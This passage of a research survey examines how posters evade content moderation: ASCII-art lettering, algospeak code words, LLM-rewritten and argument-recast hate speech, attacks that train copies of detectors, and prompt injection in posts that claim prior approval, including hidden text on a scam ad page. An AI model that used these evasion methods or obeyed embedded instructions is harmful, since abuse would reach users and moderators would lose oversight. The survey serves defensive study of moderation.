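- Mistral Nemo from Mistral

The ASCII-art attack succeeded every time on every model. By comparison, swapping characters for similar ones worked 28% of the time on o1-preview and 41% on GPT-4o. Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and the open-source classifier Detoxify also missed all the ASCII-art phrases. The language models often guessed that the text spelled "hello" or "hello world", which suggests that they recognised the format from training and filled in the most common example.

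The 100% figure comes from tests of 2024 models, using fonts that the researchers considered easy to read. They ran no user study, so it is unknown how often readers would understand the message. A model that can't read a drawing may still recognize it as one. GPT-4o identified all of the ordinary ASCII art as ASCII art, so a platform could send such posts to a reviewer, though this would also send many harmless drawings.

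Two other fonts made even this difficult. One drew letters with the control markers that language models use internally, and GPT-4o detected only 16% of these. The other filled the large letters with readable text, and GPT-4o detected none. In one case the text came from "Little Red Riding Hood", and GPT-4o treated the post as an excerpt from the story.

Berezin and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 18% by training Llama 3.1 70B further on ASCII art. But the model handled new fonts better than new phrases, and attacks using the two special fonts still succeeded 96% of the time.

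### Moderators that look at the post

Because the disguise depends on how the page is displayed, an obvious remedy is to moderate an image of the displayed post. The platform can extract the text from the image with optical character recognition (OCR) or give the image to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text.

OCR alone is a weak defence. In *VertAttack*, rendering the film reviews as images and reading them with OCR raised the accuracy of three classifiers from 7–14% to 36–41%, still worse than always giving the more common answer. OCR software normally reads across the page, so it probably returns vertical words in much the same jumbled order as the original text. Berezin and colleagues tried two OCR programs on ASCII art and got inconsistent results across fonts.

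Vision-language models do better, depending on what the letters are made of. In *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025) drew 100 negative words in seven kinds of fill and asked five models whether each image was positive, negative or neutral. Because every fill was neutral or cheerful, a model would normally answer "negative" only if it had read the large word. Hua and West (2026) repeated the test with eight newer models in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes*. The table shows the share of English words that the best model from the first study and the two best from the second detected at full image size.

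| Fill | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| Symbols | 100% | 30% | 45% |
| Digits | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Capital letters | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Emoji | 88% | 40% | 60% |
| Positive words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lines of poetry | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models look worse, but the two studies used different words and image settings, and Hua and West had only 20 words per language. Their measure also undercounts correct readings. In one sample response, Gemini read a swear word spelled with a digit and called the image neutral, which counted as a miss. The pattern within each column is more reliable. The models can read large letters filled with meaningless shapes, but when the fill is readable, they read that and ignore the letters.

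Wang and colleagues could not fix this by telling GPT-4o not to use text recognition, asking it to reason step by step, or giving it three worked examples. The examples raised detection of words drawn with capital letters from 4% to 40%, but detection of words drawn with positive words or poetry stayed at zero.

Shrinking the image worked much better. In a smaller test with 20 words, GPT-4o's detection of poetry-filled letters rose from 0% at 1200 × 600 pixels to 90% at 400 × 200, because the small characters blur and only the large shape remains. Hua and West found the same tendency in most of their combinations of model and fill, though the best size differed between models. A platform would also need to check the full-size version, because shrinking can make ordinary text illegible. Berezin and colleagues warn that a poster could otherwise hide abuse in the small text of a harmless drawing.

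Yang and colleagues tested no moderator that views images, so it is unknown whether images would help against highlighted words scattered through a review. An image would at least preserve the highlighting, but a model that tends to read whatever text is in front of it might just read the whole review. Shrinking the image would not help, since the harmful words are the same size as the rest. A simpler option, which needs no image, may be for the platform to extract the words it is about to display in bold or yellow and moderate them as a separate text.

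## Euphemisms and coded words

Posters can also replace a risky word with a harmless one. This practice is called algospeak, a blend of "algorithm" and "speak" that dates from about 2021. Codes are much older, but they were usually meant to keep other people from understanding. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) explain in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that algospeak is meant to exclude machines while remaining clear to a broad human audience. Many real codes serve both purposes to some degree.

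### How a code word spreads and wears out

"Panoramic" is a harmless example of a coded word. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in early 2020, some TikTok users started saying "panoramic" or "panini" for "pandemic", in case the platform demoted videos that used the real word. Viewers can work out the meaning because the substitute sounds a little like the original and appears in sentences where nothing else fits, such as "I haven't been to the office since the panoramic". They can then use it themselves, and after enough repetition they understand it without relying on the resemblance. In November 2022 the word appeared in a *New York Times* headline, and from then on any moderator could look it up.

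It is unclear whether the word that a code word replaces ever carried a penalty. A TikTok spokeswoman told a newspaper that users' fears about moderation were misplaced. A code word's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it evades moderation.

Fillies and colleagues describe the poster's problem as a trade-off. Let $d$ be the number of words that the poster has altered, $U(d)$ the share of the audience that still understands the post, and $D(d)$ the probability that the moderator flags it. The poster's best choice is

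$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \ge 0} \; U(d)\,\bigl(1 - D(d)\bigr), \qquad U(d) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(d-\beta)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of altered words at which half the audience no longer understands the post, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply understanding falls around that point. A community that shares more vocabulary has a higher $\beta$.

The same product shows why posters replace a code word. In an invented example, 90% of readers know the word and the moderator flags 20% of the posts that use it, so the product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the platform learns the word and flags 90% of those posts, the product drops to 0.09. A new word that only 30% of readers understand, and that the moderator flags 10% of the time, gives 0.27. The poster does better by switching, even though most readers won't understand the new word until it spreads.

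### Why an ordinary word is harder to catch than a misspelling

Like the Chinese homophones, "panoramic" is an ordinary word, so nothing in its appearance suggests a second meaning to a model. Many code words don't even sound like the words they replace. To catch one, the moderator must know current usage or notice that the usual meaning doesn't fit the sentence.

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested the detection of coded language on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, about 45% of which contained some. With four worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 detected coded language in 79.5% of the posts that used altered spelling, but in only 56.2% of those that gave an existing word or sign a new meaning. Adding descriptions of eleven ways to encode a meaning raised the figures to 94.0% and 71.1%, so the gap barely changed. Some posts contained several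 codes, so the model may occasionally have caught a post because of a different expression. The task was to detect coded language, whether or not the post broke a rule.

In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), Wan, Li and Huang collected Chinese Google Maps reviews whose writers had disguised their complaints. In the title's example, the Chinese for "newspaper eat" sounds like "not tasty" spoken quickly. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly identified the type of code for 57% of the homophones that looked like nonsense, but for only 46% of those that formed a real phrase. Both kinds work by sound, so the difference plausibly comes from how normal the text looks.

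Fillies and colleagues tested misinformation. They wrote 20 false sentences about COVID-19, disguised up to five important words in each one in seven different ways, and asked seven models whether the result contained misinformation. When the disguise was a code word, the estimated number of replacements needed to get half the sentences past the model was:

| Model | Code words needed |
|---|---|
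| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.7 or 3.7 |

Both figures are for GPT-4o-mini. By contrast, when the researchers only misspelled the words, six of the seven models still caught most sentences with five words altered.

The researchers chose the substitutes themselves, so these results apply to code words that no audience had yet learned. When asked to undo a single substitution, GPT-4o-mini restored the original wording in only 40% of cases. Fillies and colleagues did not test people, but human readers would probably struggle too. A sentence with three of its main words replaced may no longer make a recognisable false claim, in which case the moderator was not clearly wrong to pass it.

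### How much context helps

A moderator that doesn't know a word may still infer its meaning from the conversation. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, tested this on 100 messages from Discord servers associated with cybercrime, chosen because they looked hard to understand. Three graduate students and two open models from OpenAI explained what each message meant. Three other students then compared these explanations with a reference version that the first three had agreed on and a security expert had reviewed.

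| Interpreter | Message alone | With 20 messages before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 |
| Students, average | 2.7 | 5.3 |

The figures are the number of explanations that matched the reference. The students' average rose to 62.7 when they could read the whole channel history, search the web and consult a language model. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the reference came from the same students' discussions. The students were outsiders working in Japanese on mostly English slang, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well the intended readers understood the messages. They may be better evidence of how well a hired reviewer would understand an unfamiliar community's posts when seeing them one at a time.

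The models could sometimes decipher altered spellings when they had enough context. They had more trouble when a coded expression also made literal sense. In one message, the name of a food stood for illegal material, but the model interpreted it literally. In another, "djs" meant the Australian department store David Jones, but the model interpreted it as a reference to discounts. The test measured only interpretation, and a moderator might still flag a message it can't decode or allow one it can.

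Language models can define coded words much more accurately when they see more posts that use them. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B to define the in-group vocabulary of two extremist forums, and researchers who specialise in these groups checked the answers. For a misogynist forum, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the model had only the word and an explanation of what in-group language is. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word, 90.3% were correct. For the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, only 73.5% were correct with ten posts, perhaps because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which context rarely explains.

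Context can also mislead models. One of the terms was also the name of a helicopter, and its ten example posts were all about real helicopters. In a separate task, the models judged whether words belonged to a forum's private vocabulary. Adding example posts led most models to recognise more of the real terms, but also to mistake more ordinary words for forum vocabulary. De Kock and colleagues suspect that knowing the source of the posts was alone enough to make the models more likely to label a word as forum vocabulary.

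### Words newer than the training data

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so the model has no information about later slang unless someone supplies it. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) measured the effect by dating 4,271 new Korean expressions and testing 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. The table shows how often some of the models correctly defined the words, first from the word alone and then with one example sentence.

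| Model and cutoff | Older word | Older word in a sentence | Newer word | Newer word in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, October 2023 | 22.1% | 45.2% | 7.1% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, January 2025 | 64.9% | 71.9% | 25.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, January 2026 | 40.8% | 62.2% | 11.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, February 2026 | 57.5% | 70.0% | 19.5% | 41.5% |
| Average of 13 proprietary models | 34.7% | 51.7% | 11.1% | 31.2% |
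| Average of 8 open models | 11.1% | 31.4% | 1.1% | 15.3% |

Given one sentence of context, the proprietary models defined newer words almost as often as they defined older words without any. Retraining more often would have limited benefit. Each of the five models that Kim and colleagues examined year by year could define only 13–30% of the words from its own cutoff year, presumably because little text containing those words existed yet.

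A moderator may need only a rough idea of what the post is about, rather than an exact definition. The proprietary models were right on 83.3% of the newer words when they had to choose which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence. But these were ordinary Korean neologisms, all with new forms. Kim and colleagues left out old words that have taken on new meanings, as "panoramic" has. Those could well be harder because nothing marks them as unfamiliar.

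Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) came closer to that case in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*. They took 160 tweets containing ambiguous drug slang, half of them about opioids, and replaced each slang term with the name of a Pokémon character. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right about the original tweets at least 90% of the time. After the replacement, they almost never mistook an innocent tweet for one about drugs (average precision 98.1%), but they missed about two in five of the real ones (average recall 58.7%). Searching for terms on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's slang list found only one in ten.

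A model that catches only some uses of a code word could still shorten the word's useful life. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a few correct detections may be enough to reveal the new term, which people can then search for everywhere else.

### Innocent uses of the same words

A keyword filter for a code word can flag many posts that use the word in other senses. A filter for "smack", which can mean heroin, would have flagged all 5,895 tweets containing the word in Carpenter and colleagues' sample from September 2022, but only 28 of them were about opioids. GPT-5 flagged 30 tweets, including 25 of those 28. The human annotator had marked the other five flagged tweets as uncertain.

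Words used by minorities can be ambiguous in the same way. For *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), Denitto and Savoldi searched Urban Dictionary for 118 terms used by queer communities, including "bear", "tea" and "drag". Of the 3,184 sentences they found, 57.6% used the term in an unrelated sense.

A model that understands context can avoid many of these mistakes. Protecting people who use the coded meaning lawfully is harder. TikTok users have written "camping" for abortion and "accountant" for sex worker, and some use coded words to support people who self-harm. "Friend of Dorothy", meaning a gay man, goes back to the Second World War, when American law banned homosexual acts and asking directly whether someone was gay was dangerous.

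A moderator that decodes the word correctly can be a greater threat to these people than one that doesn't, if it treats any mention of the topic as an offence. A model that can decode current terms for self-harm still has to distinguish encouragement from an account of recovery. The opioid test did not require this distinction, because it counted even a public-health warning about fentanyl as "opioid-related". Carpenter and colleagues designed their method for tracking the overdose crisis and strongly oppose its use for automated censorship.

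Reclaimed slurs raise a similar difficulty, because the same word can express solidarity or contempt. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared eight systems' judgements of 300 posts with those of community members. Four were general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B) and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3 8B, ShieldGemma 9B and WildGuard). None agreed reliably with the community. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models are old and slurs are not code words, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from a glossary, which gives a word's meaning but not the writer's purpose.

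Firoozfar and colleagues recommend using code detection only as a first screen, with other models or people judging intent and harm. Removing posts just for containing a code word may also lead to more code, since creators who lose harmless posts this way have a good reason to invent new words. Nineteen TikTok creators told interviewers that the platform's moderation seemed random, often wrong and biased against marginalised groups.

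## Hate speech rewritten by language models

A coded word disguises one term and usually leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. A language model can rewrite the whole sentence in ordinary words and spelling, as many times as the poster likes. The moderator must then rely almost entirely on the meaning. Researchers face a related problem, because they have to show that the rewrite keeps the harmful meaning.

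### From new words to a new argument

Take the invented claim "People from Northtown are thieves and should be thrown out." A poster can rewrite it more or less deeply:

- **Changing words:** "Folk from Northtown are crooks and should be kicked out." The structure and the claim stay the same.
- **Paraphrasing the sentence:** "We'd all be better off if that light-fingered Northtown crowd had to leave." The structure changes too, but the post still makes the claim.
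- **Recasting the claim as an argument:** "Every town has a right to protect itself from crime. Burglaries have gone up here since the Northtown families arrived." Neither sentence insults anyone or demands anything, and readers draw the hostile conclusion themselves.

Changing the words of a hateful post mainly helps it evade moderators that rely on particular words. Recasting the claim so that the post never states the hostile part can get it past a moderator that correctly interprets every sentence.

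### Checking that the meaning survived

An easy way to get a hateful sentence past a moderator is to make it less hateful. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had open language models edit 643 hateful tweets until a BERT classifier passed them. OpenChat 3.5 succeeded with 96.7% of the tweets, but it sometimes rewrote whole sentences and reversed their meaning. When the researchers limited it to ten edits per step, its success rate fell to 45.4%.

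Language models may also soften a text without being told to. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and slang, with no instruction about tone. Linguists then rated a sample on a four-level scale from polite to taboo. Derogatory sentences became 0.87 levels milder on average, and taboo ones 1.7 levels milder. The model refused only 232 of 70,041 requests, so a poster using it would usually get a paraphrase, though often one milder than the original.

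Studies check whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning in several ways. The quickest is a similarity score, which converts both sentences into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. It can miss small changes that matter. Replacing "Northtown" with "Southtown" changes whom a post attacks but may barely change the score. Other studies use a language model as a judge. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used Qwen 1.5 4B to write paraphrases and then discard those that changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, more than 90% of the pairs that the model judged highly similar really were. Human annotators are the most convincing check, but they are slow, so their samples tend to be small.

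### The five attacks in HateBench

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, used human annotators to check a larger set of attacks. They first asked six language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT) to write about 34 identity groups, sometimes with jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's safety training. Three of the researchers labelled the 7,838 usable texts and classed 3,641 of them as hate speech.

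The researchers ran eight detectors on these texts: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and six open classifiers built on BERT or its relative RoBERTa. They did not test a general language model given a written policy. F1 scores on the unaltered texts ranged from 0.730 to 0.864, and the open classifier TweetHate scored highest.

Perspective's F1 score was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on text from GPT-4. False positives explain much of the drop, so it does not by itself show that newer models write hate speech that is harder to catch. Perspective's accuracy on acceptable texts fell from 81.5% for GPT-3.5 to 46.3% for GPT-4, and 53% of GPT-4's acceptable texts contained swearing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

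The researchers used five attack tools to alter 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all flagged. Three of the tools, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, were also used in the earlier test of character edits, but here TextFooler replaces influential words with synonyms, and TextBugger sometimes does too. PWWS also uses synonyms, and the paraphrase attack has a small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, rewrite the whole text.

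The table shows the results for Perspective. Annotators counted a text as equally hateful if it was still hateful and targeted the same group. The fourth column, the product of the two percentages before it, estimates the readable attack success rate.

| Attack | Passed Perspective | Equally hateful | Both, estimated | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2% | 76.0% | 59% | 126 |
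| TextBugger | 84.9% | 84.6% | 72% | 194 |
| PWWS | 93.3% | 71.4% | 67% | 504 |
| TextFooler | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% | 329 |
| TextFooler, group names kept | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81% | – |
| Paraphrase | 82.4% | 34.8% | 29% | 19 |

The paper's headline success rate, 96.6%, is for TextFooler against Perspective. TextFooler did slightly better against OpenAI's service (97.4%) and TweetHate (97.5%). But it often replaced the name of the targeted group, because that name strongly affects the score, and some of the rewritten texts no longer attacked the same people. When the researchers stopped it from changing group names, fewer texts evaded detection but more of them kept their meaning. The estimated share that did both rose from 71% to 81% on Perspective, and also rose on the other two detectors. These estimates are rough because the annotators read at most 30 texts for each attack on each detector.

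The paraphrase attack needed far fewer queries, but only 35–44% of its paraphrases were as hateful as the originals. BLOOMZ-3B is a weak paraphraser by current standards, so these results are little evidence of what a stronger model could do for a poster if it did not refuse the request.

Guard models can also change their verdict when the wording changes. Pinneri and Louizos tested Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma, each in two sizes, on chatbot answers. Depending on the model, 36–75% of the answers confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that the same model rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe changed to unsafe.

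An average paraphrase would change the verdict less often than these percentages suggest, because the measure counts an answer if any one of its paraphrases changes the verdict. The measure does suit a poster who keeps rewriting until something passes, as in the iterative attack that Jian and colleagues built. It is unclear how well the percentages apply to social-media posts, since chatbot answers are a different kind of text.

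### Attacking a copy of the detector

Attacks like TextFooler need hundreds of queries because they have to identify which words matter to the detector and then try out synonyms. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how the detector's score changes, so a 50-word text takes about 50 queries before the tool replaces anything. On a platform, each attempt would put the poster's account at risk.

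An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a copy of the detector. The attacker sends the detector a large set of texts once, records its answers, and trains a small model to reproduce them. The attacker then does the trial and error with the copy on their own computer and sends the real detector only the finished text.

Shen and colleagues trained copies of the three detectors on about 5,800 texts, and the copies agreed with the originals 93–96% of the time. TextFooler fooled the copies on at least 95% of texts, but only 21–50% of the altered texts also fooled the original detector. An attack *transfers* when text altered to fool one moderator also fools another. Using the copy's internal calculations to guide the attack raised the highest transfer rate only from 50% to 51%.

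The paper's speedup of 13 to 21 times is for altering one text, whether or not the attack succeeds. With the copy, the time fell from 37.9 seconds to 2.8 on Perspective and from 60.8 to 2.9 on OpenAI's service. The copy gave no speedup on TweetHate, which already ran on the researchers' own hardware. These times exclude training the copy. Far fewer of the attacks made with the copy worked, so the speedup per successful text was only about seven times.

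The saving in queries is larger. A direct attack on Perspective took 329 queries per text, so attacking about 18 texts directly would take as many queries as the 5,800 used for training. But Perspective and OpenAI's service are open to the public and return numerical scores. A poster who sees only whether posts stay up would find it much harder to collect the training data.

### What the 2026 replication found

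Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. With the same 120 texts, most success rates for the attacks on Perspective and TweetHate differed from the originals by less than one percentage point, and the largest gap was 3.5 points. Word-level attacks were again the most effective. Copying the detector also worked again, with 20–60% of the altered texts passing the real one.

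The replication also revealed that Shen and colleagues had selected texts using a lower threshold for OpenAI's service than the one they used to judge the attacks. As a result, 6 of the 120 texts counted as successful evasions before anyone had altered them. When Becker and colleagues drew 120 new texts with consistent thresholds, success rates fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points. TextFooler's rate on Perspective dropped from 96.6% to 88.3%. Some of the decline may be due to chance, since both samples are small, but the original figures were probably a little too high.

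The paraphrase results are less certain than either study's percentages suggest. In the replication, the researchers read ten successful paraphrases for each of three detectors and judged three, seven and eight of them to be as hateful as the text they reworded. The original study had put that share at 35–44%.

Some findings about unaltered text did not reproduce. The original study found jailbroken models' output no harder to classify than their normal output, but in the replication F1 scores were at least 0.1 lower on the jailbroken output. Most detectors also scored at least 0.1 lower on hate speech written by people than they had in the original study. The replication used different thresholds, which may explain part of the difference.

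To see whether newer models would still write hate speech, the researchers sent the original prompts to nine models, three of them new to the test. The table shows how many of each model's 1,836 responses were labelled hateful.

| Generator | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
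| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 1,253 |

GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b produced no hate speech, while Mistral-7B-Instruct produced more than any other model. A poster refused by one model can therefore switch to another. The tests used only simple requests and two old jailbreak prompts, one of which still worked on GPT-3.5. Newer jailbreaks might have worked on the three models that produced none.

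The increases for the four older open models are harder to interpret, because the researchers used the same versions as before. Part of the reason may be that human annotators labelled the original texts, while GPT-5-mini labelled the new ones. When the researchers tested GPT-5-mini on the original texts, it labelled 748 acceptable texts as hateful and only 270 hateful texts as acceptable.

Attacks on texts from this new collection worked about as well as before. Success rates differed from the original ones by an average of 4.7 points on Perspective and 3.8 on TweetHate, in no consistent direction. This is limited evidence about newer generators, because Mistral was the only new model that contributed any hateful texts.

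OpenAI had meanwhile replaced its moderation model with omni-moderation, which was slightly more robust. The attacks' success rates on the original 120 texts changed by about five percentage points on average, and most fell. The biggest improvement was against the version of TextFooler that keeps group names, whose success rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%. The least effective attack, DeepWordBug, still got 71% of texts past the new model.

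### Hostile claims recast as arguments

All of these attacks leave the hostile claim somewhere in the text. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, studied posts that only lead the reader towards it, which they call soft hate speech. They took 16,426 hateful posts from existing collections and extracted the target and the conclusion of each. DeepSeek-V3.1 then worked backwards from the conclusion to two statements that would support it. The underlying argument has two steps:

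$$E + D \Rightarrow P, \qquad P + M \Rightarrow S.$$

The post contains only a widely shared value and a claim about the group. Together they suggest an unstated premise, and an unstated general rule leads from that premise to the hostile conclusion, which is also left out.

In the Northtown example, $E$ is the town's right to protect itself and $D$ is the rise in burglaries. The reader infers that Northtown families bring crime ($P$), applies the rule that a town should remove whatever brings crime ($M$), and concludes that the town should remove the families ($S$). The arrows stand for plausible steps, not proof, so a reader could accept the burglary figures and still reject the conclusion.

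After annotators checked the results, the benchmark contained 4,745 rewritten items about 28 target groups in 7 domains, such as religion, gender and politics. Each item has two vaguer versions. One replaces the group's name with an indirect reference, and the other turns the argument into a casual post full of disclaimers and hints. The table shows the average share that each kind of moderator flagged as hateful.

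| Moderators | Explicit post | Recast | Recast, group vague | Recast, hostility vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trained classifiers | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| 6 general models | 89.8% | 61.0% | 41.3% | 30.1% |
| 3 guard models | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| All 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

The general models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. GPT-5 mini had the highest detection rate on the vaguest posts, at only 49.8%, compared with 91.6% on the explicit ones. Among the guard models, Llama Guard 3 1B's detection rate fell from 71.2% to 0.6%. Qwen3Guard 4B unexpectedly flagged 27.7% of the recast posts but 70.8% of those with a vague group reference. Indirect references to a group may themselves trigger a flag.

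The way the researchers selected the items makes the gap look larger than it is. They kept an explicit post only if more than seven of eleven detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were also in the main test. For the recast versions, they used two hate-speech classifiers to filter out candidates that looked hateful. This filtering probably lowered the trained classifiers' detection rates most, as they resemble the two used as filters. The selection can't explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-5 mini wasn't used to select items and its detection rate still fell sharply.

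Su and colleagues then gave three of the general models the hidden steps along with the post. On the vaguest posts, Qwen3 4B's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4% when it was given the premise, and to 94.2% when it was also given the rule. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise the hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it.

That is plausible, but the premise is often itself a hostile claim, such as that a group harms the community. Supplying it restores much of what the rewrite removed, so the final 94.2% is unsurprisingly close to the model's 93.5% on explicit posts. A real moderator would have to infer the premise, and might also infer hostile premises behind innocent posts. The experiment included no innocent posts, so it can't show how often that would happen.

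Reasoning before the verdict was not enough on its own to catch most of the rewritten posts. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b flagged 48.9% of them, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B flagged 73.5%. Gemma may also flag more acceptable posts, but the main test contains none, so it can't be used to check this.

A smaller comparison also included acceptable posts that argued for non-hostile conclusions in the same style as the hateful ones. GPT-5 mini was right on 72.6% of the mixed set, and gpt-oss-20b on only 55.1%. GPT-5 mini scored 95.1% on HateCheck, an established test of hate-speech detection. People's majority verdicts matched the intended labels in 85.7% of cases, so the task was difficult but manageable.

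### When passing a post is correct

A model that agreed perfectly with people would not flag every item in this benchmark. Three annotators checked 500 items in all three versions and judged whether a reader could infer a hostile position. The majority said yes for 85% of the recast posts, 76% of those with a vague group and 64% of those with vague hostility. GPT-5 mini's 49.8% on the posts with vague hostility should therefore be compared with about 64%. In some of the posts it "missed", the annotators saw no clear hostility either.

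A platform's rules may allow a post even if readers recognise it as hostile. Su and colleagues describe their items as "policy-compliant", meaning that they avoid explicit violations such as slurs and threats but still support a discriminatory conclusion. One example states that public institutions often ban clothing associated with a religious ideology, and that schools and governments in secular states have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. Allowing this post would be correct on a platform that prohibits only slurs, threats and direct calls for exclusion, but could be a mistake if the rules also cover content that encourages discrimination indirectly.

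The researchers gave the general models a short prompt to flag discriminatory content and any advocacy of exclusion or removal of rights. The trained classifiers received only the post, so their verdicts reflect the definition of hate used in their training labels. A low detection rate may therefore come from a narrower definition as well as from poor understanding. Because the test did not use any platform's rules, calculating an error rate from these misses would require labeling the posts under a particular platform's policy.

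The choice of policy matters most when posts resemble ordinary political argument. Detection was lowest for politics and social class, where hostile posts often look like policy proposals. GPT-5 mini flagged 84.7% of the rewritten posts about gay and lesbian people but only 20.0% of those about elites. Su and colleagues see a systematic skew in how models judge posts about social class. But OpenAI's definition of hate for its moderation service, as quoted by Shen and colleagues, covers traits such as race, religion, disability and caste, and does not mention wealth or power. Under that definition, most complaints about elites should be allowed, even if they are unfair.

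## Instructions to the moderator embedded in posts

A poster can also leave the harmful content undisguised and add a message to the language-model moderator that is meant to change its verdict, such as a claim that someone has already approved the post. Such a message is called an *embedded instruction*. It is a form of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a language model is supposed to treat only as data.

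### Why a model can mistake a post for its instructions

A language-model moderator receives the policy and the post as one sequence of tokens, with no record of who wrote each token. The platform can put a label such as "Post:" in front of the post, but a poster can type the same characters. The model has to infer from the wording and arrangement where the policy ends and the post begins.

A language-model moderator's training can lead it to follow instructions embedded in a post. Developers train these models to follow instructions anywhere in a prompt, because users put them in different places. For example, a user may paste in a long report and write "summarise this in three sentences" underneath. An instruction at the end of a hostile post looks much like that request.

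Most chat models have some protection against instructions embedded in posts. Special markers separate the developer's instructions from the user's text, and the model is trained to give the developer's instructions priority. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out that a platform's policy then ranks below the instructions of the company that built the model. Lower-ranked instructions should not override higher-ranked ones, but the model learns this order in training and may not always follow it. They conclude that a policy written as a prompt can't fully govern what the model does.

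Embedded instructions don't affect a keyword filter. If "idiot" is on its list, the filter finds the word in "you idiot" even if the poster adds that the post is harmless. A trained classifier only turns text into a score, so it can't follow instructions either. The added words may still lower that score, as the friendly word did in the 2018 attacks, but they act as padding, and a sentence about the weather might work just as well.

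Human reviewers get their guidelines from their employer, separately from the posts they review, so they don't confuse the two. They can see that the poster wrote any instructions embedded in a post, and most would probably find them suspicious. A reviewer might still believe a false claim of approval if it looked like an internal comment.

### What embedded instructions look like

The simplest embedded instruction tells the model which verdict to return. Posters may also claim that someone in authority has approved the content, describe it in reassuring terms, or imitate the format of the moderator's own prompt. Attackers with enough access to a model can also use software to search for text that shifts its answer, and that text may be meaningless to a human reader.

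A web page can contain instructions that the browser never displays but that a program reading the page's code receives. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes this problem in phishing detection, where the victim sees an ordinary page and the model also reads the hidden instructions. Social networks rarely allow hidden text in posts, so a poster there would usually have to show the instruction to readers, and an advert that visibly addresses a computer is not very persuasive. Hidden instructions are therefore a bigger concern for adverts, shop listings and linked pages than for comments.

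An attack can work even if the model doesn't label the post "safe". The attacks in *Clouding the Mirror* also caused refusals and malformed answers. If a platform publishes everything its moderator does not flag, a refusal or malformed answer lets the post through.

*Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) tested seven mainstream language-model services with simple instructions embedded in uploaded documents, and several failed to block them. These services were general assistants, though, and a model that only labels posts may be harder to divert.

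### A scam advert with hidden text

In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported an attempt of this kind on a real website. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. According to Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), the page's code also contained hidden text for any AI system that reviews adverts. The text was disguised as new system instructions and included a claim that a compliance team had already validated the advert.

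Unit 42 writes that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad checker, although it calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review in the article's heading. The discovery is good evidence that scammers are trying the technique, but it is unknown whether any ad checker read the page or would have approved it anyway.

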